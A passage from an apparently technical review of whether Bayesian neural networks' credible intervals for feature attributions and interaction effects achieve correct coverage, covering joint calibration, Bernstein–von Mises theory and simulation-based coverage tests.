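Now add the predictions at inputs $i$ and $j$. If their errors are independent, the variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}$. The proof widens the multiplier from $\alpha$ to $\sqrt2\,\alpha$, because $\sqrt2\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}$ is never smaller than $\sigma_i + \sigma_j$. The centres of the two intervals for the sum are at most $\Delta_i + \Delta_j$ apart, which gives

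$$\delta_{ij}(\sqrt2\,\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2(\Delta_i + \Delta_j)}{\alpha(s_i + s_j) + \Delta_i + \Delta_j} \;\ge\; \delta_i(\alpha) + \delta_j(\alpha) - 1$$

The last step splits the fraction in two and shrinks both denominators, which can only increase the amount subtracted. If both predictions score 1, the right-hand side is 1 and the sum must be perfectly calibrated too.

That settles the ideal case, given independence. But when two models are imperfect, the one with better-calibrated predictions doesn't always have better-calibrated effects, although Cui and colleagues conclude that it does. Their proof shows only that its effects have a higher lower bound on their calibration score, and the actual scores can be in the opposite order. Suppose one model's predictions are all 0.3 too high. The offset cancels in the four-corner combination, so the interaction effect is right. Another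 model's predictions are off by only 0.1, but they are too high at the two corners with a plus sign and too low at the two with a minus sign. Its predictions are better, but its interaction effect is off by 0.4.

Independence is the more serious problem. The predictions at two inputs come from the same weights, so their errors are usually related. Suppose the errors at two inputs each have standard deviation 1 and the posterior states this correctly, so that the prediction at each input is calibrated. The variance of the difference between the two is

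$$1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2(1 - \rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. If the posterior implies a correlation of 0.9 when the true correlation is 0, it gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 1.41. The 95% interval then extends only 0.88 on either side and contains the true difference about 46% of the time. If the posterior implies 0 and the truth is 0.9, the interval is more than three times too wide. For four corners with the same correlation between every pair, the variance is $4(1 - \rho)$, and coverage is the same as for the difference.

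For derivatives, assuming that prediction errors are independent isn't even roughly right. A gradient is close to the difference between the predictions at two very close inputs, divided by the distance between them. If each prediction had an independent error with standard deviation 0.1 and the inputs were 0.001 apart, the standard deviation of the gradient would be about 141.

Cui and colleagues' method does not make the assumption itself. Each sampled network supplies the predictions at all the corners, or the derivatives at all the inputs, so the posterior's correlations affect the width of the interval. But Property 2 does not guarantee that those correlations are right.

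### Marginal and joint calibration

A marginal distribution describes the prediction at one input, and a joint distribution describes the predictions at several inputs together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a coin. One forecaster thinks that each toss independently has a two-thirds chance of heads. Another thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the coin always lands heads and a one-third chance that it always lands tails. Both give the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, so no check on single tosses can tell them apart. But they disagree about pairs of tosses, because the first forecaster gives two tosses a 4/9 chance of landing differently and the second gives them no chance of doing so.

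An attribution is usually a difference between predictions, so it depends on their joint distribution. This suggests a version of Property 2 that doesn't require independence. If the posterior gives the correct joint distribution for the function's values at the four corners, it also gives the correct distribution for every combination of them, including the interaction effect. However, this condition is harder to satisfy and much harder to check.

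In *The Neural Testbed*, a benchmark with simulated data, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) found that some popular Bayesian deep-learning methods made poor joint predictions even when their marginal predictions were accurate. In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) studied the correlations between predictions directly. They found that the obvious test, the probability a model assigns to a whole batch of outcomes, depended almost entirely on the marginal distributions, partly because randomly chosen inputs tend to be far apart and nearly uncorrelated. They therefore chose batches of strongly correlated inputs and gave every model the same means and variances, taken from a reference model, so that only the correlations could affect the score.

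Wang and colleagues ranked seven methods on eight standard regression datasets. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that aims to sample from the exact posterior, had the best average rank, 1.8, followed closely by deep ensembles at 1.9. Dropout came last at 4.7, although it did well on ordinary marginal tests. Its poor ranking matters for Cui and colleagues because their main experiments use concrete dropout, a variant that learns how often to switch off units. Wang and colleagues tested ordinary dropout and did not compute attributions, so their result gives reason to suspect the interaction intervals but does not measure how far off they are.

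Correlated errors have the opposite effect on averages, where ignoring them makes intervals too narrow. Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026), in *Unit-level aggregation breaks coverage in causal foundation models*, examined neural networks that estimate a treatment's effect on each person. To get an interval for the average effect in a group, existing methods combine the individual uncertainties as if they were independent. If the errors for any two people have correlation $\rho$, the error variance of an average over $k$ people is

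$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big[1 + (k-1)\rho\big]$$

With $\rho = 0.02$ and 4,802 people, averaging reduces the variance about 50-fold, not 4,802-fold. On a standard benchmark with these values, intervals for individuals were wider than necessary, but intervals for the average contained the truth in only 20% of datasets. The individual distributions can't be used to correct this because they don't include the covariance between individuals. Schulman and colleagues prove that this covariance comes from uncertainty about the data-generating process, which all the individuals share. The remedy is to average within each posterior draw, as Cui and colleagues do, but it works only as well as the draws represent that shared uncertainty.

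### How outcome noise hides overconfidence

Property 2 would be of limited use even if a perfect joint posterior theorem supported it, because researchers can check only predictions of outcomes, and outcome noise can be much larger than the errors that matter for an attribution.

As an illustration, suppose the error in the function at each input has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the posterior claims 0.01. A 95% interval for the function's value then extends about 0.02 on either side and contains the true value only 16% of the time. The interval for a new outcome has to allow for noise as well:

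| Standard deviation of the noise | Coverage of new outcomes | Coverage of the function's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 93.7% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 22% | 16% |

In the first row, the model's uncertainty about the function is ten times too small, yet coverage of new outcomes falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A shortfall that small would reach two standard errors only with roughly 150,000 test cases, even if they were independent. An attribution combines noise-free function values, so if the errors at the four corners are independent, the interval for an interaction effect has 16% coverage in every row.

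A wrong noise estimate can hide the fact that a model understates its error in estimating the function. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and the function error has standard deviation 0.5, but the model puts the function error at 0.05. If the analyst sets the noise level to 1.117, the total predictive variance is correct and 95% of new outcomes fall inside their 95% intervals, but the intervals for the function contain its true value only 16% of the time. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, point out that Monte Carlo dropout makes this easy because users can adjust its noise variance until predictive coverage looks right. They conclude that good predictive uncertainty on a test set does not guarantee correct intervals for the function.

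Even without noise, a single test set would not be enough to check coverage. Sluijterman and colleagues consider the model $f(x) = ax$ with a perfectly calibrated 95% interval for $a$. Multiplying the ends of that interval by $x$ gives an interval for the function at each input. Except at $x = 0$, these intervals all contain the function's value if the interval for $a$ contains the true slope, and all miss it otherwise. The share of inputs covered in one dataset is therefore 100% or 0%, although the procedure has exactly 95% coverage over repeated datasets. On ordinary test data, coverage near 95% often means only that noise dominates and the model has estimated the size of the noise about right.

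Even then, coverage can be roughly right on average but wrong for individual inputs. In another example, the noise varies with the input, but the model assumes it is constant. About 65% of outcomes fall inside the 68% intervals because the intervals that are too wide for some inputs offset those that are too narrow for others.

### Qualities that coverage can and cannot represent

If calibrated predictions guaranteed calibrated effects, researchers could trust the error bars on an explanation. This would help a geneticist who screens thousands of pairs for interactions and needs to know how many of the discoveries are likely to be false. But an estimate with trustworthy error bars can still be far from the truth. In a dataset of Californian house prices, Cui and colleagues' largest estimated interaction was between the total number of rooms in a district and its population, at 1.53 with a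 95% interval from 0.03 to 3.03. Even if that interval comes from a calibrated procedure, the true effect may be almost nothing or twice the estimate.

Coverage for one kind of effect is also weak evidence about coverage for another. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, a 2026 paper on choosing experiments to find which factors matter, reports 92% to 93% coverage for the main effects of factors that its method correctly identified as active. It describes its intervals for interactions as only "indicative" when the budget allows few experiments.

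Coverage of the true effect also does not make an explanation faithful to a particular model, and a bank auditing its own network needs that faithfulness. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that research often conflates auditing a model with learning about the world.

An explanation can also be correct but of little use. Another of the strongest interactions in the Californian data was between longitude and latitude, estimated at 0.90 with an interval from 0.24 to 1.56. This is unsurprising, because the two coordinates together specify a location, and location affects house prices. Because the GEH uses absolute values, the estimate doesn't show where prices are higher or lower than the coordinates' separate effects would suggest, and better calibration would not add that information.

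### The case for keeping the proxy

The best argument for the proxy starts with the claim in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that only a machine-learning model as a whole, not its individual parts, corresponds to properties of the world. A researcher who wants to learn about the world from a neural network therefore has to study the function it computes, and predictions are the evidence about whether that function is right.

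The EIH and the GEH fit this argument because they depend only on the function, so if $g$ equals $f$, the estimated effect is exactly the true effect. Older methods do not guarantee this. Neural Interaction Detection, for instance, infers interactions from large weights that connect two features to the same unit in the first hidden layer. Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, so its scores can differ between models that make identical predictions. Cui and colleagues point out that training a better network does not guarantee better interaction scores from such a method. Their approach removes the error caused by this dependence on weights, although the remaining link to prediction error is looser than Property 1 suggests.

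Despite these objections, the proxy can still be used to reject models. If a posterior is badly calibrated for outcomes in a problem with little noise, it is probably badly calibrated for the function too, as in the last row of the noise table. An analyst can check this quickly before computing any attributions. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, especially when noise is large. Cui and colleagues also ran simulations and permutation tests rather than relying on it alone. A later doctoral thesis from the same group, *Interaction Detection with Probabilistic Deep Learning for Genetics* (2023), develops a new permutation procedure for genetic interactions.

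In a designed experiment, the proxy can come very close to a direct test. The agronomist can randomly assign plots to fertiliser, irrigation, both or neither, so the data include all four combinations. With 100 held-out plots per combination and noise with a standard deviation of 1 tonne, each average harvest has a standard error of 0.1 tonnes, and the interaction effect estimated from these averages has a standard error of 0.2 tonnes. If a network puts the interaction effect between 1.4 and 1.6 tonnes and the estimate from the harvests is 0.5, its interval is almost certainly wrong. The comparison uses only outcomes, but averaging removes most of the noise, the network doesn't have to extrapolate, and any correlation between its errors for the four combinations is already included in the interval being tested.

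## When does theory guarantee that the intervals cover the truth?

The agronomist can check a network against held-out plots because the trial includes all four combinations of treatments. Most datasets don't allow such a check, so a proof that a model's credible intervals cover the true effect, whatever its value, would help. Marx and colleagues' frequentist intervals have such a proof, but they are very wide. For ordinary credible intervals, the relevant proofs apply only to large samples, and under conditions that feature attributions often violate.

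### A fixed number of parameters

The classic result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which concerns a model with a fixed number of parameters and a growing number of observations $n$. Let $\theta_0$ be the true value of a parameter and $\hat\theta$ its maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. In large samples,

$$\theta \mid D \;\approx\; \mathcal N\Big(\hat\theta, \frac{1}{nI}\Big), \qquad \hat\theta \mid \theta_0 \;\approx\; \mathcal N\Big(\theta_0, \frac{1}{nI}\Big)$$

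where $I$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation reveals about the parameter. The first approximation is the theorem. It describes the posterior for a single dataset. The second is a standard result about how the estimate varies between datasets. Both have the same spread, so the 95% credible interval is roughly $\hat\theta \pm 1.96/\sqrt{nI}$, and the estimate lands within that distance of the truth in about 95% of datasets.

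The prior's effect on coverage vanishes as the sample grows because the bias it causes shrinks faster than the interval. In the agronomist's trial, the prior pulls the estimate towards zero by $\theta/(n+1)$ on average, while the posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. For a true effect of 3, coverage rises from 91.3% with 24 plots to 94.9% with 1,000.

The theorem requires that the model include the process that produced the data, that the prior give some probability to values near the truth, and that the truth not lie on the edge of the allowed range. Different parameter values must also imply different distributions of data. The weights of a neural network fail this condition, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. A useful theorem for networks therefore has to concern the function. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* warns that even when the conditions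 hold, coverage can differ from the nominal level in finite samples, particularly with an informative prior.

### Why flexible functions are harder

A flexible function has no fixed number of parameters. One way to describe it is as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, with a coefficient for each wave and no last wave. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, studied a simple model of this kind:

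$$Y_i = \beta_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0, 1/n), \qquad \beta_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \tau_i^2), \qquad i = 1, 2, \dots$$

In his leading example $\tau_i^2 = 1/i^2$, so under the prior the high-frequency coefficients are probably small. The posterior mean multiplies each observed coefficient by $\tau_i^2/(\tau_i^2 + 1/n)$, which shrinks it toward zero. This removes noise but also some real detail, and the error from losing that detail is called smoothing bias.

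The Bernstein–von Mises theorem holds for each coefficient individually, because its factor approaches 1 as $n$ grows. But at every sample size, the prior still substantially influences the estimates of some coefficients. At $i = \sqrt n$, the prior variance equals the noise variance, as in the earlier normal-prior example. If that coefficient is three prior standard deviations from zero, its interval has 41% coverage. More data don't remove this problem but move it to coefficients that describe finer detail, from the 100th with 10,000 observations to the 1,000th with a million.

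Freedman considered all the coefficients together, through the squared distance between the true function and the posterior mean. For a fixed true function, part of this distance's posterior variance is bias, which is the same in every repetition. In the leading example, the bias accounts for only one eighth of the variance when averaged over the prior. But Freedman proved that for almost every function drawn from the prior, the bias exceeds any given multiple of the posterior spread, in the positive direction at some sample sizes and in the negative direction at others. A 95% credible ball, the set of functions within a certain distance of the posterior mean, therefore has coverage near zero at some sample sizes and near 100% at others.

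Freedman concluded that anyone who wants frequentist coverage in such a model has to compute it. He extended the warning to models with many parameters, where the data overwhelm the prior only if the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. Neural networks often have more weights than training examples. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee for linear regression with many features and a low signal-to-noise ratio. Average coverage in this setting approaches the nominal level if the prior matches the distribution of the true coefficients.

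### One summary of a function

An attribution is a single number computed from the function, and its credible interval can have correct coverage even when credible sets for the whole function do not. If the attribution is a weighted sum of the function's coefficients, $\sum_i a_i \beta_i$, and the weights $a_i$ fall quickly with frequency, then the high-frequency coefficients, which the data determine poorly, contribute almost nothing to its error.

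The average slope of a function is often such a summary. If the inputs have a smooth density $p$ that falls to zero at both ends of the range, integration by parts gives

$$\int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx$$

The right-hand side is a smoothly weighted integral of the function itself, so fine detail largely cancels. The slope at a single input involves no such averaging. A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency, so the largest weights fall on the high-frequency coefficients, which the data determine least precisely.

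Castillo and Rousseau (2015), in *A Bernstein-von Mises theorem for smooth functionals in semiparametric models*, gave general conditions under which the posterior of a single summary becomes normal, with the right centre and spread. The most important is a no-bias condition, which roughly requires that the prior can approximate both the true function and the weights that define the summary. For example, when they estimated a probability density with a histogram of slightly fewer than $\sqrt n$ bins, the density could be rough if the weights were smooth enough to compensate.

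The condition can fail when the number of bins is inferred from the data. The posterior then gives more weight to a number that suits the density, which may be too small for the summary. Castillo and Rousseau prove that the theorem fails in some such cases. A model that adapts well to the whole function can therefore still give biased intervals for an attribution.

### The bias of a squared summary

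Global importance measures often square the gradient so that positive and negative slopes don't cancel, but squaring adds its own bias. Suppose $K$ coefficients each have an estimate $Y_k$ with error variance $1/n$, and the prior is nearly flat. The posterior mean of $\beta_k^2$ is $Y_k^2 + 1/n$. But $Y_k^2$ is already too large by $1/n$ on average, because errors in either direction become positive when squared. The posterior mean is therefore $2/n$ too high on average for each squared coefficient, and $2K/n$ too high for their sum.

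If the true sum of squares is well above zero, its posterior standard deviation is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the bias is negligible only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Castillo and Rousseau prove a theorem for the sum of squares after subtracting $2K/n$. For smoother functions, they can use fewer coefficients and need no subtraction.

Rosa (2026), in *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method*, simulated two settings with an effective sample size of 10,000 and 1,085 coefficients. In both, none of the 500 uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true sum of squares. Subtracting a constant raised coverage to 95.2% in one setting but left it at zero in the other, where the prior's shrinkage added a bias that depended on the true coefficients. Rosa shows that Castillo and Rousseau's condition for normal priors omits this second bias. A correction that varies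 with each posterior draw brought coverage to 97.0% and 95.4% in the two settings.

Intervals can cover the truth too rarely even for a plain average. Rosa also fitted a 64-bin histogram to 1,000 observations, and intervals for the mean of the distribution had 84.6% coverage. The prior acted like 64 imaginary observations spread evenly over the range, which is enough to shift the estimated mean by about one standard error. For the integral of the squared density, coverage was 5.4%.

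The amount of data needed depends on the problem. *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems for reversible diffusions* (2025) tested nonlinear summaries of an unknown function that steers a randomly moving particle. Doubling the observation time raised the coverage of 95% intervals from 66% to 90% for one summary and from 79% to 95% for another. Rosa bounds the distance between the posterior and its normal limit at a given sample size, but in the worked examples the bounds contain unspecified constants and depend on the smoothness of the true function.

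### Deep Bayesian neural networks

Liu (2019), in *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied this theory to feature importance in networks. The measure is the mean squared partial derivative over the $n$ observed inputs:

$$\psi_j(f) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2$$

Liu's first theorem states that if the posterior concentrates around the true function at a given rate, the posterior for every $\psi_j$ concentrates around the true importance at least as fast. A supporting result gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, for true functions that a suitably small network can represent. The number of features does not appear in the exponent.

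The second theorem concerns coverage. It first subtracts an estimate of the bias from $\psi_j$, giving a re-centred version $\psi_j^c$, and then states that

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\psi_j^c(f) - \hat\psi_j^c\big) \to \mathcal N\big(0,\; 4\|H_j f_0\|_n^2\big)$$

Here $f_0$ is the true function and $\hat\psi_j^c$ is an unbiased estimate of its importance score. The operator $H_j$ takes the derivative in feature $j$ and then applies the transpose of that operation. As in the finite-dimensional case, the posterior has the same spread as an unbiased estimate, so Liu concludes that a 95% interval covers the true importance 95% of the time. A third theorem extends this to all features jointly. Joint coverage matters for selecting features because, with 100 irrelevant features and independent 95% intervals, the chance of at least one false selection is 99.4%.

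The assumptions are demanding. The network must be able to represent the data-generating function, exactly or closely enough for practical purposes. The outcome noise must be normal with a known variance, and the number of features must stay fixed as the data grow. Many of the weights must be zero, and none may exceed 1 in absolute value. The second theorem also assumes that the posterior concentrates around the true function, and the intervals must come from the exact posterior.

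Finally, the width of the network must grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. A condition on growth can't be verified from one network and one dataset, although Liu argues that popular image classifiers satisfy it because they have about 1,000 output units and 14 million training images, and the square root of 14 million is about 3,700. Liu's simulations of learning accuracy used 50 hidden units per layer, which is more than $\sqrt n$, since 100 to 2,000 observations give a $\sqrt n$ between 10 and 45. A fixed width satisfies the condition formally, but the approximation may still be inaccurate at these sample sizes.

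The first theorem also needs more than accurate predictions. Take two features spread evenly between 0 and 1, and add the hidden unit $\max(0,\, 0.01x_1 - x_2)$ to a network. The unit's weights are within Liu's limits. It is active on only 0.5% of inputs and changes the predictions by a root mean square of 0.0003. But wherever it is active, its slope in $x_2$ is −1, so a feature with no effect now has an importance of 0.005. Narrowing the active region can make the ratio of squared slope to squared prediction error arbitrarily large. The posterior has to avoid such units, which a small prediction error does not guarantee.

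Liu's simulations used 25 to 200 features, of which five were relevant. Across 20 repetitions per setting, importance scores converged faster than predictions. The scores converged even when the network could not represent the true function, though more slowly. To test the second theorem, Liu compared the posterior's standard deviation with the theoretical value and its shape with a normal curve. Both matched more closely as the sample grew to 10,000.

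Liu did not count how often the intervals contained the true importance. The right spread and shape do not guarantee coverage, because an interval can also be in the wrong place. If a normal posterior had the right spread but its centre were off by two standard deviations, its 95% intervals would have 48% coverage. The intervals in Rosa's simulations also failed because their centres were misplaced.

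In a separate test, Liu selected features whose re-centred intervals excluded zero and compared this method with eight others on F1, which combines the share of selected features that are relevant with the share of relevant features that are selected. With 200 features and 500 observations, Liu's method scored 0.92, and the best alternative, a lasso with a safeguard against false discoveries, scored 0.87. With 25 features, several methods did equally well. These scores show how well the intervals separated relevant from irrelevant features, but they don't measure coverage, because an interval can exclude zero and still miss the true importance.

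### A wider family of models

Deng, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees*, extended the approach to any model of the form

$$f(x) = \phi(x)^\top \beta$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of transformations of the input. These could be the last hidden layer of a trained network or a smoothed version of the splits in a random forest. Only the coefficients $\beta$ are uncertain. With a normal prior and normal noise their posterior is also normal, so sampling the importance scores is easy. The team, which included Liu, kept the same importance measure.

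The theorems require the posterior to converge to the true function, and they explicitly limit how large a function's derivative can be relative to the function, which rules out the problem with the narrow hidden unit. Some limit exists for any fixed list of differentiable transformations, but it can be large and can increase as the list grows, and the list must grow for the model to approximate arbitrary functions.

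The coverage theorem also requires the true function to have a finite average square and the number of independent directions in which the derivative can vary to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The second condition means that $2K/n$ must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which explains why Deng and colleagues do not need re-centring when a feature has a clear effect. But their experiments with random transformations used $\sqrt n \log n$ of them, which grows faster than $\sqrt n$, so the condition may not have held.

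Another problem is that they centre the limit on the true importance, whereas a Bernstein–von Mises theorem centres it on an estimate that varies between datasets. Taken literally, their result would centre the posterior on the truth in every dataset, so the intervals would always contain the truth and coverage would be 100% at every level.

Deng and colleagues simulated 240 scenarios, 20 times each. Of these, 144 were semi-synthetic, with features from census and heart-disease records and simulated outcomes that depended on five features. They measured prediction error and how well the posterior mean of $\psi_j$ ranked the relevant features above the others. No model was best in every scenario. Forest-based scores usually did best with many features and little data, but a model that sums a separate curve for each feature could do better in larger samples with many categorical features. Models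 that predicted better generally ranked features better.

A ranking provides no information about coverage, because adding 0.1 to every importance score would leave the ranking unchanged but could move every interval away from the truth. As Deng and colleagues acknowledge, the intervals also omit uncertainty about the transformations, which the method treats as known even when they come from a network or forest trained on limited data.

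### Features with no effect

A squared measure causes the most trouble in feature selection, which depends on recognising features that have no effect. If the true function does not depend on feature $j$, the true importance is exactly zero, the smallest value it can have. As with the absolute slope for flag colour, practically every posterior draw is positive, so an equal-tailed interval, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, can never contain zero. Its coverage is 0%, and a rule that selects features whose intervals exclude zero would select all of them. With five relevant features among 200, the F1 score would be about 0.05. A one-sided interval from zero to the 95th percentile always contains zero, so the same rule would select nothing.

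Liu points out that the uncorrected interval never covers a true importance of zero, and re-centres it for that reason, but the theorem still doesn't guarantee coverage in this case. The normal approximation treats the importance measure as linear near the true function, but the measure squares a slope, and a square is flat at zero. In Liu's theorem and in that of Deng and colleagues, the limiting variance contains $H_j f_0$, which is zero for a feature with no effect, so the limiting distribution is a single point. This implies that the error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but it doesn't determine coverage. Castillo and Rousseau exclude features with no effect by requiring a positive variance.

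We can work out what happens in a simple model. Suppose a feature's mean squared slope is the sum of $K$ squared coefficients, and each coefficient has a nearly flat prior and an estimate with error variance $1/n$. With $n = 1{,}000$, coverage of the uncorrected 95% interval is approximately as follows:

| True importance | One coefficient | 50 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 95% | under 1% |
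| 1 | 95% | 67% |
| 10 | 95% | 92% |

With one coefficient, the intervals fail only for effects extremely close to zero, but with 50, the bias of $2K/n = 0.1$ also makes them fail for features with real effects.

When the true value is zero, subtracting $2K/n$ moves the intervals to roughly the right place and raises coverage from 0% to 99.9%. The intervals are then about $\sqrt3$ times too wide, because the posterior adds its own spread to squared estimates that already include error. Both false and correct selections become rare. With a single coefficient three standard errors from zero, the re-centred interval for its square excludes zero in 35% of datasets, while an ordinary interval for the coefficient does so in 85%. If a feature's effect has a consistent direction, an interval for its average slope is a better basis for selection than one for its mean squared slope.

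### Conditions that data analysis often breaks

A misspecified model can produce narrow intervals around the wrong value. In the earlier example of straight lines fitted to $x^2$, as the data grow, the intervals for the slope and the mean squared slope both narrow around 1. The mean squared slope of the true function is 4/3, so coverage of the true importance falls to zero. Liu leaves misspecification to future work.

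Fixing the noise level in advance is also risky. If the real noise in the agronomist's trial were three times the assumed level, the estimates would vary three times as much as the posterior implies. Coverage would approach 49% as the number of plots grew, so more data would not fix the problem. The usual remedy is to estimate the noise level along with the model's other parameters, but neither Liu's theorems nor those of Deng and colleagues cover that case.

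Approximate posteriors need their own theorems. In the rain gauge example, the two gauges' readings have a correlation of 0.99. Variational inference with independent normal distributions ignores the posterior correlation between the two slopes and makes each slope's standard deviation about seven times too small. In large samples, the exact 95% intervals have 95% coverage, while the approximate ones have 22%.

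The guarantees for networks also concern importance averaged over the data, while a heatmap or an explanation for one loan applicant concerns a single input. The slope at one input depends heavily on fine detail in the function, so smoothing bias can be as large as the interval. Shapley values and occlusion differences don't involve slopes, but they also depend on the function at particular inputs. The ordinary Bernstein–von Mises theorem also covers local attributions in a model with few parameters, such as the agronomist's, but not in a flexible model.

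### Consistency without coverage

Some recent theorems about explanations guarantee consistency, which is weaker than coverage. A posterior is consistent if it concentrates around the truth as the data grow. Suppose an estimate has a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$, but the posterior around it has a standard deviation of only $1/n$. Both shrink to zero, so the posterior is consistent. But with 10,000 observations, the 95% interval is a hundred times too narrow and covers the truth only 1.6% of the time.

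Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, prove consistency for a network built to be interpretable. Functional ANOVA splits a function into an average, a curve for each feature, a surface for each pair of features and so on:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}} f_S(x_S)$$

Each component averages to zero over any one of its features, which makes the split unique. Earlier networks of this type had to include every candidate component from the start, so in practice they modeled interactions between at most two features. Park and colleagues' sampler adds and removes components as it runs and can include interactions among three or more features.

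Their theorem states that, for every component, the posterior probability of an error larger than any fixed amount tends to zero. It assumes that every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring, so it would not apply to data with two columns that record the same floor area in different units. It gives no rate of convergence or limiting distribution, so it implies nothing about the coverage of a 95% band.

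The experiments do not establish coverage either. Park and colleagues assessed uncertainty through predictions on eight real datasets, where their model was competitive with other Bayesian methods. They also plotted 95% credible bands for the effects of individual features on Boston house prices, where the true curves are unknown. They knew the true components in simulated data with 50 features, but measured how well the estimated size of each component separated real effects from absent ones, not how often the bands contained the true curves.

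## How often do the intervals cover effects that are known?

Large-sample theorems don't establish how the intervals behave for a particular model with an approximate posterior and limited data. Simulations with known effects can test this directly. Unlike Liu and Park and colleagues, some researchers have counted how often their intervals contain the true effect. For nominal 90% or 95% intervals, the measured coverage ranges from over 99% to under 25%.

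### The standard test

A coverage test has five steps:

1. Choose a data-generating function, a distribution for the features and a noise level.
2. Compute the true attributions from that function, using the same attribution method and reference values as the intervals.
3. Simulate a dataset, fit the model from scratch and compute an interval for each attribution.
4. Record which intervals contain their true values.
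5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new datasets and divide the number of hits by the number of repetitions.

For example, if the agronomist's fertiliser has a true effect of 2 tonnes, the exact coverage is 93.6%. In a thousand simulated trials, about 936 of the intervals should then contain the true effect, with a standard error of 8.

The test has to refit the model each time, because repeating only the explainer's queries, as the BayesLIME test does, leaves out the error from the training data.

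A simulation that generates every dataset from the same function measures coverage at that function. Drawing a new function from the prior for each dataset mainly tests whether the posterior is computed correctly. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) uses draws from the prior to check neural networks that approximate posteriors. Networks trained on 3,000 or 30,000 simulations generally gave intervals with too little coverage. The prior and the model were correct by construction, so the error must come from the approximation.

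Simulated features are often simpler than real ones, so some tests use semi-synthetic data, which keep the real features. In an earlier version of their paper, Cui and colleagues also kept the real outcomes, added a known interaction to them, such as a product of two features, and checked how highly their method ranked it. The method did best or tied for best on housing and bicycle-rental data, but SHAP and the lasso did better on an energy dataset with about 600 rows, too few to train a good network. This design can test a ranking, but it can't measure coverage, because the real outcomes may already contain an interaction of unknown size between the same two features. Measuring coverage would require simulating the whole outcome, so that the total effect is known.

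When coverage is too low, the intervals may be too narrow or in the wrong place. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), a simulation study of treatment effects, uses a second measure that helps to tell these apart. Bias-eliminated coverage is the share of intervals that contain the average estimate $\bar\theta$ instead of the true effect:

$$\frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf 1\{\bar\theta \in A(y_k)\}$$

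where $K$ is the number of simulated datasets. In the earlier normal-prior example, the 95% interval has only 41% coverage for a true effect of 3. Its bias-eliminated coverage is 99.4%, so the interval is more than wide enough for the variation between datasets. It misses because the prior pulls its centre towards zero.

### How many repetitions are enough?

Cui and colleagues tested their interaction intervals on simulated data with eight features and seven interacting pairs. They trained on 20,000 samples, which is a lot for eight features. Their model used linear regression for the separate effects and a Bayesian neural network for the interactions. With 11 clusters, the Group Expected Hessian ranked the true interactions clearly higher than competing methods did.

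They also plotted calibration curves for three dropout methods, along with the 95% intervals from one simulated dataset with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. The intervals were wide, and Cui and colleagues call them conservative, meaning that they contain the true effect more than 95% of the time.

Seven interactions in one dataset are weak support for that description. The observed coverage has to be a multiple of one seventh, so it can be 86% or 100% but never 95%. If the intervals were independent and had 95% coverage, all seven would contain their true values in 70% of datasets. With 80% coverage, this would still happen in 21%. Seven effects can reveal a serious error in the middle of the curve, because the probability that seven calibrated 50% intervals all contain their true values is 1 in 128. But they cannot show which of three dropout methods is best calibrated unless the differences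 are very large.

For $R$ independent datasets and true coverage $c$, the standard error of the observed coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{R}}$$

With 50 datasets and 95% coverage, the standard error of the estimated coverage is about 3 percentage points. A procedure with true coverage of 88% would appear to have coverage of 90% or more in 44% of such tests. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point takes about 1,900 datasets. Each dataset requires training a new model, which helps explain why tests with neural networks tend to be small.

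Many effects per dataset are not a substitute for many datasets. Fifty datasets with 28 pairs of features provide 1,400 intervals, but the intervals from one dataset share a fitted model and often miss together. If the correlation between any two hits in the same dataset is 0.3, the 1,400 intervals contain as much information as

$$\frac{1{,}400}{1 + 27 \times 0.3} \approx 154$$

independent ones.

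*RECAP* (2026), a paper on calibrating intervals for models defined by a simulator, shows how to present such results. It reports coverage at each of twelve fixed parameter settings, using 1,000 or 5,000 datasets per setting, with a margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side. For an observed coverage of 90%, the margin is 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 datasets and 0.8 with 5,000.

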